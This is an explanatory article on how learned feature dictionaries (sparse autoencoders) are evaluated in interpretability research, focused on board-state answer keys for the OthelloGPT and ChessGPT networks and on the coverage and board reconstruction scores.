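# Board-game models and compiled transformers as tests of learned feature dictionaries

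## What is a learned dictionary, and why is it hard to check?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. One of its main tools is the learned dictionary, a set of directions in the network's internal space. Adding a few of these directions together approximates the network's state on any one input. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something the network represents, such as Arabic script or a knight on a particular square. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of what the model represents. Two other kinds of network allow a partial check. One kind learns to predict the moves of Othello or chess games, where anyone can work out the position of every piece. In the other, a compiler writes the weights from a program, so the network does no learning.

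### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations. Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or parts of words; in a game transcript, moves or single characters) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. Rotating the whole stream, and those matrices to match, would therefore leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason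 to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything on its own.

Most neurons are hard to read in practice, though they look more promising because a nonlinear function inside each layer acts on every coordinate separately and so gives single coordinates a special status. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how readable neurons are in small models trained on children's stories. They had a language model describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use only that description to sort new passages by whether the neuron fires. Guessing gets half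 of these right. The language model got 56.5% right for neurons in an ordinary narrow network and 86.6% for neurons in a wide network that lets only eight per layer fire at a time. When the researchers compressed the sparse neurons into an ordinary dense layer, each dense neuron carried a mixture of about 150 of them.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A feature here is a property that the network itself represents, though Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a sharper definition is hard to give. They demonstrated superposition in tiny networks, one of which had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other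 three. When the features were made rare, it stored extra ones as well. Overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. However, rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far this carries over to large networks.

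### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie along overlapping directions, reading them means finding the directions. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that takes an activation x, converts it into a long and mostly empty list of strengths f, and rebuilds the activation from that list. In the standard form:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

Each entry of f belongs to one latent, the learned unit of the dictionary. The encoder matrix E and the biases b and c determine how strongly each latent responds. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts all of these over many activations to reduce

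loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets the price of activity. The SAE sees no labels, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Dictionaries are usually much larger than the activations they describe. Bricken and colleagues trained some with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Their design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents on each input.

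In a two-dimensional example, three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of E are the same three vectors, b is zero and every entry of c is −0.5. The activation (3, 2) produces 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the first latent, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for the second and −3.4 − 0.5 = −3.9 for the third, which ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is therefore 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 1.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the strengths sum to 4, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9.

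Now suppose that the network stores two features here, one along each axis. Another dictionary with a latent pointing along (3, 2) could reconstruct the activation exactly using only that latent, at a strength of about 3.6, for a loss of 0.36. This dictionary is more accurate and sparser, but its latent represents neither feature. A small dictionary has too few latents to give every activation its own, but a large enough one can. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input would reconstruct everything perfectly and contain no structure.

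### Scores that need no answer key

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number for judging whether an SAE was working, and reported that they found nothing satisfactory. Researchers have since relied on several partial measures.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. A low L0 keeps each decomposition short enough for a person to read. L0 does not measure whether the latents are the right ones, as the (3, 2) latent shows.

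Variance explained compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − average x‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good score means that an SAE has found the right directions. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some directions were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they found were mainly the frequent ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while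 another design explained two thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The directions in this test switched on independently, which makes them a crude model of language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlation and hierarchy to the artificial features in *SynthSAEBench* and still found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the network's predictions. Researchers swap the activation for its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and record the error in predicting the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the formula as

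loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the prediction loss of the untouched network, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost anything looks good beside it. The 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

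Automated interpretability scores the latents themselves. One language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict where the latent will fire. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a variant called fuzzing, in which the second model judges whether the highlighted words in a passage fit the description. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well on such tests. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" earned a high score for this unit, although it is far too broad.

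A latent can also be easy to describe and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. Bricken and colleagues had warned that an SAE, which is trained only on activations, might pick up structure in the training text that plays no part in the network's function. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting models. The interpretability scores were close to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Latents from the random models differed in that they tended to track one or a few tokens and did not grow more complex in deeper layers, but the scores barely reflected this. Korznikov and colleagues left the network intact and constrained the SAE, forcing its directions to stay near their random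 starting points. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. The constrained SAEs also scored about the same as normal ones, 0.73 against 0.72, when the researchers edited latents to change one fact in the network's output and leave related facts alone.

These scores are also less stable than their averages suggest. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, and the average interpretability score varied by about half a percent. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the ten or twenty best latents on one random draw of examples did not reliably overlap with the best on another. Choices such as the text corpus and the describing model together affected scores more than the SAE's design did.

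Labelled text does not guarantee a reliable check. In one benchmark, researchers train a classifier that confuses, say, profession with gender, switch off the dictionary latents most associated with gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin ran an artificial version in which a perfect dictionary existed, and that dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

### Probes, precision and recall

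A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on labeled activations to detect one chosen property. To detect a knight on f3, for example, they collect activations from positions with and without a knight there, then fit a weighted sum of the coordinates that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new games, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

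A latent can also serve as a classifier if we count "active" as "yes". Suppose a latent fires on 50 positions, 40 of which have a knight on f3, and the whole sample contains 100 positions with a knight on f3.

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 40/50 = 0.8. A latent can reach high precision by firing only in a few unmistakable cases.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the latent catches, here 40/100 = 0.4. A latent that fires on every position has perfect recall and tells nobody anything.
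- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.53. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a latent needs both to score well.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the strength of the response and needs no cut-off between "on" and "off". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. It takes no account of how rare the property is, and for rare properties a high AUROC can go with poor precision.

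### Three meanings of ground truth

All of these need an answer key, and researchers use "ground truth" for three quite different keys.

Some answer keys list facts about the world that the network models, such as whether a knight stands on f3 in a chess game. That fact follows from the moves and the rules of chess, so researchers can establish it without examining the network. But such a key cannot show whether the network represents the fact in that form, or at all. Researchers also have to choose which facts to include. Gao and colleagues checked dictionaries against 61 labelled properties of text and conceded that their test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

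A key can instead list the variables that the network computes with. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes this distinction for explanations of single predictions. It counts an explanation as correct if it names the inputs that drove the output, even if the network relied on a spurious correlation. The word "feature" is similarly ambiguous. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), interpretability researchers typically use it for any meaningful information they can extract from activations, without claiming that a matching factor exists in the process that generated the data. For a trained network, researchers have to start by hypothesizing what the variables are. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a test for addition. The experimenter guesses which directions hold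 the carried 1, overwrites them with values from a different sum, and checks whether the answer changes as the rules of addition require. A match supports the guess, but other variables could also pass the same test.

The remaining kind of key comes from recordings of a biological system. Heap and colleagues recount that in the 1990s Olshausen and Field showed that sparse coding could explain the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex, which physiologists study with their own instruments. Such a key describes how a brain responds to images, but not the true components of the images or the variables of an artificial network.

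In a board game, the true state of the board is known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used this to define a set of yes-or-no properties of the board. They scored dictionaries on how well single latents track these properties (coverage) and how much of the board can be recovered from the latents together (board reconstruction). Linear probes can read the board from the game networks' activations, so the properties plausibly correspond to the networks' own variables, but they may not match them exactly. In a compiled program, the network's variables are known because the compiler assigns each one its place in the network.

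## Do networks trained on game moves represent the board?

Scoring a dictionary against the board makes sense only if the network's activations represent the board. OthelloGPT and ChessGPT receive only a list of moves as input, so researchers have had to test whether the networks compute the position from it. Most of the evidence comes from Othello, the simpler of the two games.

### The two networks

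Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, one playing black and the other white. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first. Each disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs wins. The list of moves shows which squares are full, but because a disc can change colour many times, working out who owns each square means replaying the game.

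Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT to continue lists of Othello moves. The network has 8 layers, a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, which follow the rules but involve no strategy. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it was relying on memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

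Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, introduced ChessGPT, which has the same architecture. It learned from 16 million human games on the chess site Lichess, and reads each game one character at a time as text such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. From this accuracy and earlier work with probes, Karvonen and colleagues infer that both networks model the board.

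Legal moves alone would be weak evidence that a network represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven very tall columns and may choose any column that still has room. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions. Random moves are legal much less often in Othello, but the example shows why researchers also looked inside the network.

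### From nonlinear probes to linear ones

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. For probes with a hidden layer, which can combine coordinates nonlinearly, the error fell to 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. A powerful enough probe might work out the board from the moves by itself, but the random network's activations also carry some information about the moves, and the same probes failed there. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but nonlinearly.

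A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the board state read by the probe would change the network's moves. For one square in a given position, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported a different state, then repeated the edit at each following layer. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing legal moves and wrongly included illegal ones as errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59, which memorised statistics about real games would hardly explain.

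*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then found that the same network does represent the board linearly. The only change was to the probes' labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours" in this paper, "theirs" in some later work) instead of as black or white. At the best layer, linear probes scored 99.6% with these labels and 75.0% with black and white. The nonlinear black-and-white probes had reached 98.7%.

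The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer, which reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They had to edit several layers for this to work, possibly because later layers still use what earlier layers wrote before the edit, or because the network counteracts the edit.

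### Why the labels matter for an answer key

The rules of Othello treat the two colours alike. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu pointed out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that a player needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found the same distinction in the network's attention heads, which carry information between token positions. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others attend only to the opponent's.

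A linear probe cannot translate between mine/theirs labels and black/white labels. Suppose the network stores one signal for whether the disc on d3 is mine or theirs and another for whose turn it is. The disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move. In the other two cases it is white. A linear probe scores each case by adding an ownership term to a turn term. The two black cases together contain each of the four terms once, and so do the two white cases, so both pairs have the same total score. No threshold can therefore separate the black cases from the white ones.

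The 75% score is close to what this predicts. On average over a game, roughly 53% of squares hold a disc, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get 47% + 53%/2, or about 74%, of squares right.

Suppose a dictionary contains a latent that fires exactly when the player to move has a disc on d3, but the answer key lists "black disc on d3". If each colour is to move half the time and owns the square equally often, half of the latent's firings match the key, and it fires for half of the black discs, so its F1 score is 0.5. It would score 1 if the key used "mine" instead of "black", because it tracks the network's own variable perfectly. Nanda and colleagues called this the danger of projecting our preconceptions, because black and white seem the natural labels to a person looking at a board.

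A key that lists only what stands on each square can also omit features the network uses, such as which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could identify these discs with F1 scores up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" direction changed the predicted moves as if the flip had not happened, reducing the average error from 1.69 to 0.49.

### Current measurements

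In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) retested the original OthelloGPT on 1,000 held-out games. Their linear probe classified 99.40% of squares correctly after layer 5, 99.48% after layer 6 and 99.43% after layer 7, counting layers from 0. At layer 5, the probe got an average of about 0.4 squares wrong per board.

Another test checked whether the internal board changes as the rules require. It used 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc, each paired with another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc alone, so the two move lists differ only in the last token. The probe's reading of who owned the disc differed by about 14 logits between the two lists, which changes the odds by a factor of roughly a million.

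The network still makes illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 complete games, drawing each move at random according to the network's probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. Spread evenly over the game, that would be about 0.2% of moves. Li and colleagues found a lower rate, 0.01%, because they checked only the top-ranked move, whereas random draws sometimes pick an unlikely one. The probability that the network assigned to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The paper's caption describes this as the chance for a single move, but its appendix defines the curve as a total accumulated over the game. Cao and colleagues then looked for signs of such violations in the activations.

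### Does the network track the whole board?

A network that tracks the board should respond identically to two move lists that lead to the same position. Vafa and colleagues test this by checking whether the network accepts the same continuations after both lists. A companion test takes lists that lead to different positions and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal after only one of them. Neither test needs a probe. Both use continuations of several moves because different positions can have the same legal next moves.

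The results depend on the training games. Cao and colleagues recount that the failures occurred in a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games between human players. It predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not show these failures. Random play reaches far more varied positions, and the championship set had only about 140,000 games. The good result for random Othello games may not carry over to ChessGPT, which also learned from human games, though from over a hundred times as many.

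In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues suggest why a network might recover only part of the board. They took a network trained to predict moves in 1 million Othello games and trained it further to output the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. The network had recovered enough of the board for its original task of predicting moves.

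Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer a theory of how this comes about. They call a disc useful in a given position if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. Training rewards good predictions of the next move, which creates direct pressure to represent useful discs. Useless discs benefit only indirectly, in two ways:

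- Pre-caching: later token positions can read earlier activations through attention, so information that is no help now may improve a prediction several moves later.
- Circuit sharing: the network applies the same weights at every token position, so whatever it learns to compute where a disc matters, it also computes where the disc does not.

To measure these influences, Rofin and colleagues trained a small Othello network and fitted linear probes to it. They then repeated the training run with the same starting weights and order of games. At each step, they split the change in the weights into the parts due to direct pressure, pre-caching and sharing, and calculated how far each part moved the board readings towards their final values. Direct pressure helped useful discs, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.85 to 12.38 on the researchers' scale, but had no clear effect on useless ones (−4.69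 to 2.74). Sharing helped useless discs (2.93 to 9.91), and pre-caching helped them a little (0.55 to 3.05). The probes accordingly read useless discs better than chance but less well than useful ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

A dictionary may therefore miss a board-state property partly because the network represents it weakly in positions where the property doesn't affect the next move. However, Rofin and colleagues studied a single training run of a 6-layer network, half as wide as OthelloGPT and trained on about 5 million games, and measured the influences only for the 16 central squares. The effect on a probe's accuracy cannot be large in OthelloGPT, since the probe gets 99.4% of all squares right, including those that don't affect the next move.

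### How the board is encoded

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard also found board representations of this kind in other language models trained on Othello. Two 2026 studies examined the form of these representations.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained single networks on two games at once. One pair was ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Another was ordinary Othello and a variant that deletes trapped discs and has different rules for legal moves. The paper fitted separate probes for each game and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.95 for the first pair and 0.67 for the second. In both cases, editing the board of one game with the other game's probe directions worked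 nearly as well as using the correct ones, so the network mostly shared one board representation between the games.

A third pair of games used identical rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the same square had a different name in each game. The similarity between corresponding directions was 0.03, no higher than chance. But the single rotation that best aligned all of one game's directions with the other's raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. The two sets had the same internal geometry but different orientations, so a single board fact, such as "my disc is on d3", can have two almost perpendicular directions in one network. A dictionary latent aligned with one of them would not detect the fact when the game used the other vocabulary.

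Whether a network tracks a board also depends on how often the training data make that board useful. Some move lists are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant that deletes discs, but they lead to different boards. Beyond about move 12, random games of the variant almost never produce such a list. On these lists, probes at layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%.

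Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, questioned whether the directions for different squares are separate at all. An ordinary linear probe for Othello has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a state, and nothing in it connects "mine on d3" with "mine on d6". Their probe builds every combination from shared parts:

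score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

Here rₛ is a vector for the square s, f_c is a vector for its state c (empty, mine or theirs), and B is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the activation. B represents the whole position, and multiplying it by the two vectors reads out one square. With 52 numbers per square vector and 2 per state vector, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. Compressing the ordinary probe to about the same size, by keeping only its 80 most important dimensions, reduced its accuracy to 85%.

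The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, which the network never saw. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% for a probe trained on artificial activations in which each square and state had its own random direction. The probe's design and the statistics of Othello positions therefore explain only part of the geometry.

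Edits based on the shared parts and edits based on the 192 ordinary directions both changed the predicted moves almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues show that the separate directions can be rewritten as squares combined with states, but they do not claim that OthelloGPT itself stores the board in that form.

### What a dictionary test can assume

We can safely assume that almost the whole board is linearly readable in OthelloGPT trained on random games, and that the directions involved affect the predicted moves. But those predictions probably don't depend on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layers at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and at which the network ranked the moves correctly. From about the middle of the game, the move ranking was sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then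 few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcut.

Neither the probes nor the edits show that each square is a separate feature. Lee and colleagues found that two different descriptions of the same activations steer the network about equally well. Suppose, for example, that a and b are each 1 if the player to move owns a particular square and 0 otherwise, and that the network stores only their sum, a + b, and their difference, a − b, along two directions. A linear probe can still read a perfectly, because a is half the total of the two stored values. An edit that raises both values by the same amount changes a and leaves b alone. A dictionary that found the sum and the difference would have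 found the variables the network stores, but it would score lower if it were graded on whether it found a and b.

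## How is a dictionary scored against the board?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each of the two game networks, using the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, where linear probes recover the board well. They scored the SAEs on coverage and board reconstruction, which both measure how well the latents match the board.

### Turning the board into yes-or-no properties

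A board-state property is a function that takes a board and returns 1 or 0. The main chess list has one property for each combination of square and piece. Each side has six kinds of piece, so there are 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties. Othello has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128, one for each square and owner. The researchers also wrote a shorter list of strategic chess properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

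Othello discs are scored as "mine" and "yours", the labels that linear probes can read, according to an appendix of the paper, although the main text calls them black and white. In chess, the researchers score only the activation at the full stop after a move number, as in "3.", when white is about to move, so white's pieces are always "mine". This also avoids characters in the middle of a move, such as the "f" in "Nf3", where it is unclear which board the network should be representing.

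Scoring only white's turns hides some of what a latent does. One latent fired for a knight on e7 when white was to move and for a knight on e2 when black was to move. The researchers suggest it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. Scored only on white's turns, it would look like a detector for a black knight on e7.

### Coverage

A latent has a strength and a property is either true or false, so the researchers need a cut-off. They set it at a fraction t of the highest strength that the latent reaches in a large sample:

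φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t · fᵢᵐᵃˣ, and 0 otherwise

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i on activation x. If the latent's maximum strength is 10 and t is 0.2, it counts as "on" above 2. The researchers tried values of t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best was usually 0.2 or lower.

Each latent is now a classifier that they can compare with any property g in the list G:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_t max_i F1(φᵢ,ₜ ; g)

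To compute coverage, Karvonen and colleagues find the highest F1 score that any latent achieves for each property, then average these best scores over all the properties. A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has a latent that is on exactly when the property holds. Rare properties count as much as common ones. In an invented example on their slides, the best scores are 0.99 for a white pawn on b6 and 0.23 for a black queen on h7, and both have equal weight in the average.

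### Board reconstruction

The other score uses many latents at once. It relies on an assumption about how latents behave, namely that a latent is usually right when it fires but may fire in only some of the cases where a property holds. The calculation has three steps:

1. On 1,000 training games, the researchers measure the precision of every latent for every property. If a property holds in at least 95% of the positions where a latent is on, the latent gets that property as a label. It can have several labels or none.
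2. On 1,000 separate test games, they rebuild each board from the latents. They mark a property as present if any latent with that label is on, and as absent otherwise.
3. They compare each rebuilt board with the real one, compute an F1 score over all its properties, and average over the test positions.

Writing P(x) for the rebuilt board and b for the real one, the formula is

reconstruction = (1/|D_test|) Σ_x max_t F1(P(x) ; b)

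Karvonen and colleagues stress that another way of rebuilding the board could produce qualitatively different results. Their rule, for instance, marks a property as present whenever any latent with that label is on, so errors from different latents can accumulate. Suppose ten latents have the same label and each is on in 100 positions, made up of the same 95 correct positions and five incorrect ones that no other latent shares. Every latent passes the 95% test, but the rebuilt boards show the property in 145 positions, of which only 95 are correct, so precision falls to 0.66.

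### One dictionary, two very different scores

Suppose a property holds in 400 of 1,000 positions, and a dictionary has four latents for it. Each latent fires on a separate set of 100 positions, and the property holds in 98 of those 100.

For coverage, only the best latent matters. Its precision is 98/100 = 0.98, its recall is 98/400 = 0.245, and its F1 score is

2 × 0.98 × 0.245 / (0.98 + 0.245) = 0.39

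For board reconstruction, all four latents pass the 95% test and share the label. Together they fire 400 times and are right 392 times, so precision and recall are both 392/400 and the F1 score is 0.98. (The actual score computes F1 across the properties of each board, but the latents combine in the same way.)

Coverage measures whether the dictionary has one latent for each property. Board reconstruction measures whether someone could work out the position from what the latents reliably imply. The researchers found much higher reconstruction than coverage for piece locations, and they attribute this to latents that detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a latent reliably indicates both pieces but does not activate when only one of them is present.

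Coverage can also exceed reconstruction. A latent with a precision and recall of 0.9 contributes 0.9 to coverage but nothing to reconstruction, because its precision is below the required 0.95.

### Could very narrow latents rebuild the board?

The reconstruction formula does not penalise a latent for firing rarely. The larger SAEs in the study had 8,192 latents, enough for 64 per Othello property. If each of the 64 fired on a different 1/64 of the cases where the property holds, with a precision of 0.98, together they would recover the property almost perfectly, but the best single latent would have an F1 score of about 0.03.

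The separate test games rule out pure memorisation. A latent that fires on a single training position has perfect precision for everything on that board, so it would get a label for every piece. Those labels would be useless in a new game unless the same position came up again, which almost never happens after the first few moves of random Othello games. Human chess players, however, repeat popular openings thousands of times. A latent that only detects the familiar text of one opening could carry labels for all the pieces moved so far and still be right in new games.

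Cao and colleagues reuse both scores and label a latent only if it fires on at least 10 positions. This threshold removes labels based on one or two chance firings but still allows quite narrow latents.

A dictionary of narrow latents can therefore do well on reconstruction if the situations they detect recur, but its coverage would be low. This is a good reason to report both scores, and Karvonen and colleagues judge an SAE method by whether it does well on both. Low coverage is still hard to interpret on its own. If the network itself stores the pawn on e4 and the knight on f3 as a unit, a faithful dictionary will have a latent for the pair, which lowers its coverage.

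### Choices that affect the scores

The researchers chose the properties and acknowledge that the scores depend on their preconceptions. Many of their latents tracked surface features of the text, such as particular tokens. These latents did not lower the scores, since neither score has a penalty for latents that match no property. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) later reused the 768 chess properties and the coverage score. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used both scores to compare a new SAE design with four older ones and found little difference between them.

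Neither score gives credit for identifying empty squares. In Othello, the list of moves alone shows which squares are empty, so a latent could track this without tracking which discs have flipped. In chess, at least half the squares are empty in every position, so counting them could give a dictionary a high score even if it identified the pieces poorly.

The chess scores also leave out pieces on their starting squares, for a similar reason. Early in a game most pieces have not moved, so much of the board can be predicted from a token's position in the text. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with an SAE trained on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board. The SAE's reconstruction score was 0.52 with the unmoved pieces and 0.01 without them.

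The choice of cut-off is less clear. The printed coverage formula uses the best cut-off t for each property, but the accompanying text describes trying each t and keeping the best overall coverage. The results can differ. Suppose one property's best latent scores 0.8 at t = 0 and 0.6 at t = 0.2, and another's scores 0.4 and 0.7. Separate cut-offs give an average of 0.75, but a single cut-off gives at most 0.65. Cao and colleagues' version of the formula uses a single cut-off for all properties.

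The reconstruction formula has a related problem. As printed, it uses the best t for each test board, which someone reading an unknown position could not find without already knowing the board. Choosing one t for the whole test set would give a much smaller advantage, because there are only ten values to choose from.

The two papers also average reconstruction differently. The 2024 formula computes an F1 score for each board and then takes the mean, so every position has equal weight. Cao and colleagues compute one F1 score over every square of every position, so crowded boards have more influence. For example, if the latents recover 1 of 5 discs on an early Othello board and 57 of 60 on a late one, with no false alarms, the F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.97, and their mean is 0.65. Pooling the two boards gives 58 of 65 discs and an F1 score of 0.94. Reconstruction scores from the two papers are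 therefore not directly comparable, even for the same SAE.

### What the random network and the probe control for

A coverage of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline in Karvonen and colleagues' study is an SAE trained on a network with the same architecture but randomly initialised weights. This network has learned nothing about the game, but its activations still carry information about the transcript, such as how many moves the players have made. The baseline also accounts for luck, since the best of several thousand latents at the best of ten cut-offs will match many properties to some extent by chance.

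The random network does very well on some properties. Its SAE scored 0.95 for reconstructing whether the player to move still has a queen, compared with 0.97 for the trained network's SAE. Queens tend to disappear as a game goes on, so the move number is a good predictor. The random network's SAE scored only 0.01 for reconstructing the locations of individual pieces, so a high score there must depend on something the trained network learned.

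The contrast is sharper than in language models, where automated interpretability scores barely distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this may be because many concepts in language are rare and closely tied to particular words, so even random weights may preserve structure that looks meaningful. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in this way. The type of random network also matters. In the language models, networks with random weights of the same overall scale as the trained weights resembled the trained network more than freshly initialised networks did. The board-game study used a freshly initialised network, which may therefore be a fairly easy baseline to beat.

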